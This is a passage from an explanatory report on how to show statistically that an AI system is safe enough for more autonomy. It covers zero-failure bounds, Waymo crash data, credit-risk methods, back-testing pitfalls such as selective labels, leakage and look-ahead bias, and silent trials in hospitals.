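Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the shortest of those distances for deaths. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that police recorded for human drivers in the same areas, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive.

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers | Can the two be told apart? |
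|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer | Yes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Yes |
| Head-on, with an airbag deployed | 9 crashes, 13 expected | No |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision), with an airbag deployed | 19 crashes, 30 expected | No |
| Death alone | No separate figure | No |

The result for serious injuries is based on very few events. Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% interval for a count of three extends only to about nine, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Differences this large can be detected far sooner than the 20% improvement that Kalra and Paddock considered.

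The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles without one. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, we would expect about 1.9 crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of none. The rule of three puts the upper bound on Waymo's rate at 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate.

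Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) counted two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's responsibility. That is one per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million. But a 95% interval based on two events runs from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, so by this measure Waymo's cars could be several times more dangerous or several times safer than human drivers. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles. Waymo has driven about a seventh of that.

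*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the American road-safety institute IIHS, gives some independent support for the results on injuries. It describes the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, which found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The second figure is based on 64 crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not have to publish their mileage.

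Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since the new version might be much worse. Waymo replies that splitting the data reduces statistical power, and that it tests each release separately before deploying it. Both points are sound. The combined record is good evidence that the service has been safer than human driving so far, but weaker evidence about the safety of the next version. How much weaker depends on what changed, and can't be determined by counting miles.

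### Bounds for loans that rarely default

Banks face a similar problem with their safest borrowers. A group of loans with no defaults gives an estimated risk of zero, which no prudent bank should use. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, replace this estimate with an upper confidence bound and use the bank's ranking of its borrowers to make it more precise.

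Suppose a bank has 1,750 loans in grade A, its safest, 1,000 in grade B and 250 in grade C, and none has defaulted. The bank is confident that A is no riskier than B, and B no riskier than C. The most pessimistic assumption about A that respects this order is that all three grades are equally risky. All 3,000 loans then count as evidence about A. For B, the most pessimistic assumption is that it is as risky as C, which leaves 1,250 loans. Grade C has only its own 250. With confidence level γ, the bounds are:

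- *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)<sup>1/3,000</sup> = 0.10% at 95% confidence
- *p*<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)<sup>1/1,250</sup> = 0.24%
- *p*<sub>C</sub> ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)<sup>1/250</sup> = 1.2%

Without the ranking, the bound for A would be 0.17%. If one loan in grade C defaulted, the three bounds would rise to about 0.16%, 0.38% and 1.9%. The bound for A would rise even though no loan in A had defaulted, because the method uses grade C as evidence about A.

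The clinic could use the same method by sorting referrals into risk bands. The bounds would be valid only if the bands were in the right order. If the AI consistently misses one kind of cancer, it may put those patients in the safest band, and the bound for that band will be too low.

### Adding what is known before the test

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a probability distribution describing what assessors believed about the failure rate before testing. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and others developed, they state only the partial beliefs they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains this approach and applies it to autonomous vehicles.

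In a simple version, the assessors hold with probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than a low value ε, and they want to show that it is no higher than a limit *p*. After *n* cases without failure, the most pessimistic prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining probability just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from a good one. The probability that the system meets the limit is then at least:

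θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

Suppose the limit is one harm in 1,000 decisions and ε is one in 10,000. The table gives the number of clean cases needed to be 95% sure that the harm rate is below the limit. The rule of three, which uses no prior, requires 3,000.

| Prior probability that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
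| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,330 |
| 90% | 830 |

A strong prior removes the need for most of the testing, while a weak one makes the requirement slightly stricter than the rule of three. At 95% prior confidence, the formula would require no testing at all, so the result depends on whether the assessors can justify the prior. If a harmful outcome occurs, the most pessimistic prior would assign probability θ to a failure rate of zero. The harm rules out that rate, so the system could never pass. Assessors therefore also have to state a minimum failure rate above zero.

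Evidence for a prior has to come from outside the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes some work that draws on the record of earlier, similar systems, and other work that carries evidence from one software version to the next, assuming the change was an improvement. With the second approach, Waymo would not have to restart its mileage count at each update or ignore the update, but someone would still have to show that the new version is no worse. For a clinic's first AI, there may be no comparable system with known outcomes, so a prior confidence of 90% would be little more than the developer's opinion.

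Some statisticians object to deliberate pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can mislead when people use them in later calculations, and argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose one system has 3,000 clean cases and another has 250. Their upper bounds are 0.1% and 1.2%, so the second looks twelve times as dangerous although neither has harmed anyone. A manager who chose between them by these bounds would always favour the one with more cases.

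*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds makes the estimate even more pessimistic. If an AI works in ten steps, each tested separately on 300 cases without failure, the bound for each step is 1%. Adding the ten bounds suggests that up to 10% of cases could go wrong. But if the tests were independent, the ten results together put the bound on the total at only 1%.

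The objection is strongest when an organisation has to compare risks, such as when choosing between two services. The check before extending a system's autonomy is narrower. It tests whether harm is below a fixed limit, and a cautious bound is appropriate for that. The clinic should keep its best estimate alongside the bound and use the estimate to compare options.

### When errors come together

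The calculations so far treat each case as independent evidence, but errors often come in clusters, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of cases. This is a particular danger with AI because a single system applies the same blind spot to every patient. Twenty specialists have different blind spots, so a cancer that one would miss may go to another who would catch it. If the test happens to include no patients with the kind of cancer the AI misses, thousands of correct results will not reveal the problem, and if it includes several, the same error will harm all of them.

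When cases fall into groups of *m*, the effective sample size is roughly:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the AI's late diagnoses cluster by referring practice, with 50 patients per practice and a ρ of only 0.02. Its 8,300 patients then provide as much information as about 4,200 independent patients. If the specialists' errors do not cluster, the clinic needs about 12,400 patients per group to restore the planned power, and intake takes a year instead of eight months.

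Pan and colleagues show the effect in monthly counts of disengagements (when a test car leaves autonomous mode) reported in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The estimated trend in Waymo's rate was slightly downward, at −0.021. But Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and correcting for this raised the standard error of the trend from 0.011 to 0.016. After the correction, the data no longer ruled out that there had been no improvement.

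The economy creates the same problem for loans. Pluto and Tasche adapt their bounds to correlated defaults, and *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) sets out the assumptions involved. In the usual model, one shared factor affects all borrowers, so a good year for the economy can make a risky portfolio look safe. If that factor accounts for 12% of the variation in borrowers' finances, the bound for the 250 loans in grade C rises from 1.2% to about 3.2%, as if the bank had only 94 independent loans. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) similarly adjusts conservative Bayesian inference for cases where one failure changes the chance that the next run fails.

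Repeated runs of a language model are an extreme case of correlated results. Running the clinic's AI 12 times on each of 250 referrals produces 3,000 results, which give a good deal of information about its consistency, but there are still only 250 referrals. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the rate of harm among new patients, and using all 3,000 results would wrongly lower it to 0.1%.

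Having a second AI check the first also helps less when their errors are correlated. If each misses 1% of serious cases and their errors are independent, both will miss the same case only once in 10,000 serious cases. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli had raised the same problem with separately written versions of a program, and held that no experiment could justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. To show directly that the pair misses fewer than one serious case in 10,000, the clinic would need about 30,000 serious cases with no joint miss, and it has about 20 a month.

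## Back-testing on past cases

A live test of the clinic's AI would take 14 to 20 months, including at least 12 months of waiting for outcomes. A back-test avoids the wait by having the AI decide referrals that the specialists decided a year or more ago, for which the outcomes are already known. The clinic then compares the AI's decisions with what happened to the patients. This can take days, and it puts nobody at risk.

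A back-test avoids the delay that comes with any test on new cases, but it has weaknesses. People rather than the AI made the decisions that led to the outcomes, conditions may have changed since then, and the AI may already have information about the outcomes.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the system. The clinic fixes the model version, instructions, thresholds and connected tools, and changes none of them during the test.
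2. Take cases from after the end of the system's training data, because a system may simply remember cases it has trained on. Statisticians call this temporal validation.
3. Give the AI only what the specialists had when they decided. That means the referral as it arrived, without later letters, test results or corrections, and with web search turned off.
4. Score the decisions against matured outcomes. Every patient needs a full 12 months of follow-up, including those who moved to another hospital.

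Suppose the clinic runs the test in December 2026 on a system whose training data end in December 2024. Referrals from January to November 2025 qualify, and they include about 22,000 discharges, five times the 4,200 needed for a comparison with a fixed limit. But if the system uses a language model trained on text up to January 2026, no referral qualifies, because all those after the cutoff are less than 12 months old. An organisation with a long outcome delay may never be able to run a clean back-test of the newest models. It can test an older model, or use earlier cases and check whether the newer model learned their outcomes in training.

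How testers choose cases can also reveal the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) discusses tests that draw their questions about companies from later news reports. Companies that have shut down appear in fewer reports, so the test will contain few questions about them, and a forecaster can score well by assuming that companies survive. The clinic would make the same mistake if it took its cases from patients who are still registered, because that would leave out those who died.

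### Outcomes that past decisions hid

The hardest problem in back-testing is selective labels, which arise when past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A lender cannot learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court cannot learn whether a defendant it detained would have offended if released. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision process that the AI is supposed to improve.

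Suppose that in one month of 2025 the clinic's specialists read 3,000 referrals, discharged 2,000 patients and gave the other 1,000 an appointment. The AI now reads the same referrals and would also discharge 2,000 patients, though not quite the same ones.

| | Specialists discharged | Specialists gave an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| AI would discharge | 1,800 patients, 15 late diagnoses | 200 patients, result of discharge unknown |
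| AI would give an appointment | 200 patients, 5 late diagnoses | 800 patients, not discharged by either |

The AI and the specialists agree on 87% of the referrals, but whether the AI stays within the clinic's limit of 1.5% late diagnoses depends on the 7%, or 200 patients, whom the AI would have sent home and the specialists chose to see. If the project team leaves them out, it will report 15 late diagnoses among 1,800 discharges, or 0.83%, and the AI will seem safer than the specialists, whose rate was 1%. If none of the 200 would have had a late diagnosis after being sent home, the AI's rate is 15 in 2,000, or 0.75%. If all of them would have, it is 10.75%. The AI stays within the limit only if no more than 15 of them would have.

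The clinic can narrow the range because it knows what the specialists found at those 200 appointments. If they found 20 serious diseases, most of those patients would probably have been diagnosed late if they had been discharged. Counting all 20 puts the AI's rate at 1.75%, which is over the limit. This is an estimate, since some of the diseases might not have been diagnosed within 12 months. A lender that refused 200 applicants has no such information about them.

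### Estimating the missing outcomes

Off-policy evaluation uses records of one way of deciding to estimate how another would have performed. Its simplest form is inverse weighting, which gives extra weight to patients whom the specialists discharged although they usually gave similar patients an appointment. For the *n* patients whom the AI would discharge, the estimated rate of late diagnosis is:

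*R* = (1/*n*) Σ *D*<sub>i</sub>*Y*<sub>i</sub> / *e*(*X*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *D*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the specialists discharged patient *i* and 0 if not, and *Y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a late diagnosis followed. The term *e*(*X*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the specialists would discharge a patient with the recorded details *X*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose 1,750 of the AI's 2,000 discharges are plain cases. The specialists discharged 1,700 of these (97%), with 10 late diagnoses. The other 250 are ambiguous, and the specialists discharged 100 of them (40%), with 5 late diagnoses. Each late diagnosis counts as 1/0.97, or 1.03, among the plain cases and 1/0.4, or 2.5, among the ambiguous ones. The weighted total is 22.8 late diagnoses in 2,000 discharges, or 1.14%, compared with an unweighted rate of 0.83%.

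More than half of that total comes from five patients, so the estimate is imprecise, and a 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The method fails completely where the specialists never took the AI's action. If they always see patients with a certain kind of lump, *e* is zero for those patients, and the archive contains no discharged patient to represent them. Even a very large archive cannot show what would happen if the AI sent such patients home.

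Inverse weighting also assumes that the specialists acted only on what the records contain. In the example, it implies about 8 late diagnoses among the 200 missing patients, while the appointments revealed 20 serious diseases. Chance could explain part of the gap, but the specialists may also have had unrecorded information, such as what a family doctor told them by telephone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains single estimates only by assuming that no such information mattered and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. Where decision-makers may have seen more than the algorithm does, the paper derives a range of possible values, and only for certain measures of error.

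*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called contraction, which gets round unrecorded information by using differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. The most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a stricter one releases 800 of 1,000. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes the court knows, and detains the 100 it considers most dangerous. If fewer of the remaining 800 offend than of the stricter judge's 800, the algorithm has made better choices than that judge. Contraction needs a lenient judge with many cases, and it cannot test the release of anyone whom the most lenient judge would detain.

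In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas to bail decisions in New York City. In their simulations, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could reduce crime, which included failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, it could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers estimated those defendants' outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They also checked how far the results would hold if the jailed defendants were more dangerous than their records indicated.

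Lenders call their version of the problem reject inference. A lender might see that 8% of accepted applicants in a certain score band defaulted, and assume that refused applicants in the same band would have defaulted one and a half times as often, at 12%. The multiplier is a guess, and the back-test can be no more reliable than that guess. If the refused applicants borrowed elsewhere, their credit-bureau records are more informative than a guess, although the other lender may have offered different terms. The most reliable method is to approve a small random share of the applicants the lender would normally refuse and accept the losses. A clinic could not ethically do the same by discharging a random share of the patients its specialists want to see.

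In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose using experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes where the experts nearly always make the same decision. They warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even if the records contain everything the experts knew. Their method is reasonable for training a cautious system but weaker as a test of whether the AI could replace the experts, because it assumes the experts' shared judgement is correct.

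### When the decision changes the outcome

The outcomes in the archive depend on how people carried out each decision at the time. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sets out a causal framework for such records, notes that many predictive methods wrongly treat past decisions and outcomes as independent. A borrower who repaid a loan at 6% interest might have defaulted at 15%. If the AI would have approved the same borrower at 15%, the recorded repayment does not show that its decision was right.

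The same applies to the 1,800 patients whom both the AI and the specialists would discharge. Suppose the specialists' discharge letters often ask the family doctor to repeat a blood test after six weeks, and those tests catch some diseases early. An AI that sends a discharge notice without that request would cause more than 15 late diagnoses among the same patients. The clinic should therefore compare whole actions, including the advice given with a discharge, and treat an action as untested if the archive has nothing like it.

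Systems that work through several steps are even harder to back-test. If the AI would have asked a patient whether the pain wakes her at night, the archive will contain her answer only if a specialist asked the same question. The testers can leave the answer blank, which puts the AI at a disadvantage, or have another model make one up, which means the result depends partly on the made-up answer.

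### Clues in the records, and the Epic sepsis model

Leakage occurs when the AI receives information in a test that it would not have when deciding a real case. In medical records, this information often comes from clinicians, who write down orders and suspicions before anyone enters a diagnosis.

The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's own studies at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

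*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Part of the disagreement with Epic was over how to identify sepsis. Epic had used billing codes alone, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the university's statement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

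A later study at the same hospital showed how much the timing of the data matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the model on 77,582 stays in three ways:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
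| Only those before any sign that clinicians were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The second row can still overstate the model's usefulness, even though every prediction in it precedes the official onset of sepsis. In 85% of cases, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test by then, so its predictions could reflect their suspicion. When Kamran and colleagues removed the predictions made after such orders, the remaining ones were not useful. An Epic spokesperson replied that organisations using the model in other workflows had reported benefits for patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

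Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 live encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, or 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. The original version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

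The new version is clearly better, but results still varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37, and between 74% and 87% of flagged encounters were false alarms. The live alerts may also have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

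### Language models that know what happened

When a language model is back-tested on a past case, its training data may already include the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak's shares tripling on news of a government loan. A model trained on later text may predict the share price from memory. Hiding later documents during the test does not remove this look-ahead bias.

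Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured the effect by creating it deliberately. They trained two copies of a model on text that differed only in whether its news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions gave the outcomes. They scored forecasts by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, so lower is better. One document that gave the outcome lowered the average score by about 0.01, 16 documents lowered it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

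Even a partial memory helps a great deal. Suppose the model's honest forecast has a squared error of *b*, and memory moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − *w*)²*b*, so the undeserved gain is:

*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b* × *w*(2 − *w*)

When *w* is one half, the model gets 75% of the benefit of being given the answer. The gain also grows with *b*, so leakage improves results most on the cases that the model would otherwise get badly wrong. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This is especially dangerous when testing for rare harm, because the late diagnoses are the cases in which everything looked fine at the time.

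Developers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after the cutoff, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, because a model's knowledge goes stale as events move further past its cutoff. A contaminated model would show the same pattern. With better controls, such as forecasts that related models had made in real time, Zhang and Stadie found clear signs of leakage in one recent model, GPT-5.5, whose advantage dropped by 0.078 at its cutoff. They found none in several others, but their tests could miss effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

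The cleanest of several remedies researchers have tried is to train a model only on text from before the test period. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares date-limited models with versions exposed to later text, using the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. Exposure to later text raised the ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another. But an organisation cannot test a commercial model this way, because a specially trained substitute is a different system.

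Another remedy, described in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026), is to prompt the model to recall what happened to a share and then reduce the influence of that recall on each word of its answer. The largest correction cut one model's average back-tested return by 67.1%. Across eleven models, the correlation between rankings in the back-test and after the cutoff rose from 0.779 to 0.846. The tester needs access to the model's internal score for each possible word, which many commercial services do not provide.

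Telling the model to ignore later events works less well, and letting it search for older documents can make the problem worse. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) breaks each model's reasoning into separate claims and estimates how much each claim influenced the forecast. The table shows the share of that influence that came from information published after the forecast date, for 1,942 questions whose outcomes preceded the models' cutoffs.

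| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier knowledge | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| The same, with the model reviewing its own answer | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Search limited to earlier documents | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Limited search, with a separate check of every claim | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Search engines let later facts through because web pages carry wrong dates or change after publication. The separate check removed most of these facts and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

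How much this matters depends on the decisions. Training text contains a lot of news about large companies, but it usually doesn't include what happened to an individual patient, unless the developer trained the model on the same hospital's records. Lending is somewhere in between. Training text is unlikely to include whether a particular bakery repaid its loan, but it may include which industries did badly in the following two years. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* uses a simple check that a hospital or lender could adapt, which is to give the model only a name and a date and see whether it still predicts a definite outcome. If it does, and is right more often than the base rate would explain, the back-test is contaminated.

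### Testing until something passes

Back-tests are easy to repeat, so teams change an instruction or a threshold, rerun the system on the archive and keep the version with the best result. Some of that improvement will be luck. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that are all exactly at the margin, so that each has a 2.5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or about 40%. Versions of the same system make many of the same errors, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%.

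Investors call this back-test overfitting, and Li and colleagues cite standard corrections for it, which require an honest count of the versions the team tried. The clinic can instead divide its 22,000 past discharges by date. The developers can use the earlier months as often as they like, while the independent committee holds back the most recent 4,200 or more for one final test. If the system fails and the developers revise it in response, the next attempt needs a new batch, because the old cases influenced the revision. With 2,000 discharges a month, another batch matures about every two months.

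### The traffic-light test for banks

Bank supervisors have long used a standard method to interpret back-tests. Each day, a bank's risk model forecasts a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception, and an accurate model should have two or three exceptions in 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sorts the results into green, amber (often called yellow) and red zones. The percentages below are derived from its tables.

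| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Accurate model (1% of days) | Model with exceptions on 2% of days | On 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model that is wrong twice as often as it should be still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. A stricter threshold would catch more bad models but also reject more good ones, and the Basel Committee uses three zones because no single threshold keeps both errors low. In the amber zone, the bank can present further evidence about its model, and its capital requirement rises with each additional exception. (The approval of such models involves much more than this test.)

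The clinic could borrow the zones, but they are better suited to spotting trouble in a system that has already passed a stricter test, and green should not count as a pass. The traffic-light test assumes the model is accurate until the data contradict it, whereas a non-inferiority test starts by assuming the AI is unacceptable. With 2,000 discharges and an expected rate of 1%, the Basel rule would start the amber zone at 28 late diagnoses. An AI with a true rate of 1.5%, exactly at the clinic's limit, would still fall in the green zone about a third of the time.

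### What US bank supervisors now expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the main US guidance on checking bank models since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes outcomes analysis as comparing a model's outputs with what happened, and lists back-testing as one way to do it. If the results persistently fall outside the bank's performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Under the guidance, validation should generally come before first use, and a bank that cannot wait should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

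The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies also withdrew their 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). European law, by contrast, requires banks to validate their internal credit-rating models regularly, and *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026) counts back-testing as part of that duty.

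The new US guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves the choice of controls to each bank's general risk management. It covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language-model agent that reads an application and approves the loan. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) notes that the agencies planned to ask for information about such systems. For now, a bank that wants to give such a system more autonomy has to decide for itself what counts as a convincing back-test.

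## Running the AI in parallel with human decision-makers

In parallel running, the AI decides each new case while people decide it as usual, and only the human decision takes effect. Hospitals usually call this a silent trial, and software engineers call it shadow mode. Because the cases are live, testers can see whether the AI receives the right information at the right moment. They cannot see this in a back-test because they assemble the cases afterwards.

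### Setting it up

1. Freeze the system, as for a back-test. Any change starts a new test.
2. Connect it to the live feed. The AI receives each referral when the specialists do, through the connection it would use if it were in charge.
3. Log each decision with the time and the software version. The log also records failures, such as a referral that the software could not open.
4. Keep both sides blind. The specialists do not see the AI's decisions, and the AI does not see theirs.
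5. Collect the outcomes later. The clinic links each pair of decisions to what happened to the patient over the next 12 months.

*STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs such trials on pathology slides at three institutions. It regularly searches the laboratory's records for eligible cases, sends each slide to the model once, and stores enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct what happened to every case. If a run fails, the software logs the retry separately. The clinic would also need to run each case only once and log retries separately, so that nobody could rerun a case and keep the better answer.

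### Faults that appear only in live use

Running the AI silently on live cases prevents it from using later records, such as a blood result that arrived two days after the referral. It can also show that the testers chose their past cases badly. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models inside hospital records, warns that researchers sometimes exclude past patients for reasons nobody could have known when the prediction was made. A live system has to decide those patients' cases too. A silent run also shows whether the data connections work and whether answers arrive in time to be useful.

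A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto exposed a fault that would have made a model useless. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery, and it had an AUROC of 0.90 on past images. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) ran it on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020 while clinicians treated the children as usual, without seeing the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

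The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the researchers first gave the model the child's age and the side of the kidney. That barely helped. The main cause turned out to be the image format, because the model had trained on JPEG files and was now receiving PNG files. Converting the images raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team had found this fix with the first trial's data, so it retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUROC was at least 0.91. (The outcome was whether surgeons operated, so the trials partly measured agreement with surgeons.)

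Other silent trials mostly confirm what earlier tests found. EAGLE is a model that predicts from an ordinary microscope slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of first treatment. Laboratories often use a rapid test, which takes about two days and uses up scarce tissue, followed by full genetic sequencing, which takes about 18 days. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed skipping the rapid test when EAGLE's score was very high or very low. They chose three pairs of cut-offs using earlier samples, then ran EAGLE silently at a New York cancer centre for four months in 2024. The table covers samples from primary tumours, and the silent trial had 197 of these.

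| | Earlier samples | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.890 |
| Rapid tests avoided, strictest cut-offs | 25% | 18% |
| Rapid tests avoided, loosest cut-offs | 43% | 43% |
| Negative results that were correct, loosest cut-offs | 95.2% | 96.3% |

EAGLE's answers were ready in a median of 44 minutes. The 95% interval for the new process's score is 93.0% to 99.2%, and the rapid test alone had historically scored 95.4%, so the new process could still be slightly worse. The result also comes from only one centre. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.83 for EAGLE on past samples from another centre, although about 40% of those samples were not from primary tumours, and EAGLE performs less well on these.

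### What silent trials have measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026) screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 silent evaluations from 16 countries, among them the EAGLE trial. The trials overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what clinicians on site had established about the patients, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. Researchers also gave relatively little attention to how people would use the tool. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said that some trials focused on measures that were not clinically useful. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system "has passed a silent trial" unless the developer says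 what the trial measured.

No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet, but an international consortium, CANAIRI, is developing some. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) set out its aims in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. They want hospitals to use silent trials not only to measure accuracy but also, for example, to choose risk thresholds, test the workflow, check fairness among local patients and involve patients in the evaluation. Kwong and colleagues did some of this in Toronto, where 68% of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire supported the use of AI in their care. Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool. A hospital that chooses its thresholds during a silent trial will need new cases to test them.

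### Why concordance is weak evidence

Parallel running first shows concordance, which is how often the AI agrees with the specialists. Organisations often report it, as those running Utah's prescription pilots have done. But errors that the AI shares with the specialists count as successes, and cases where only the AI is right count as failures.

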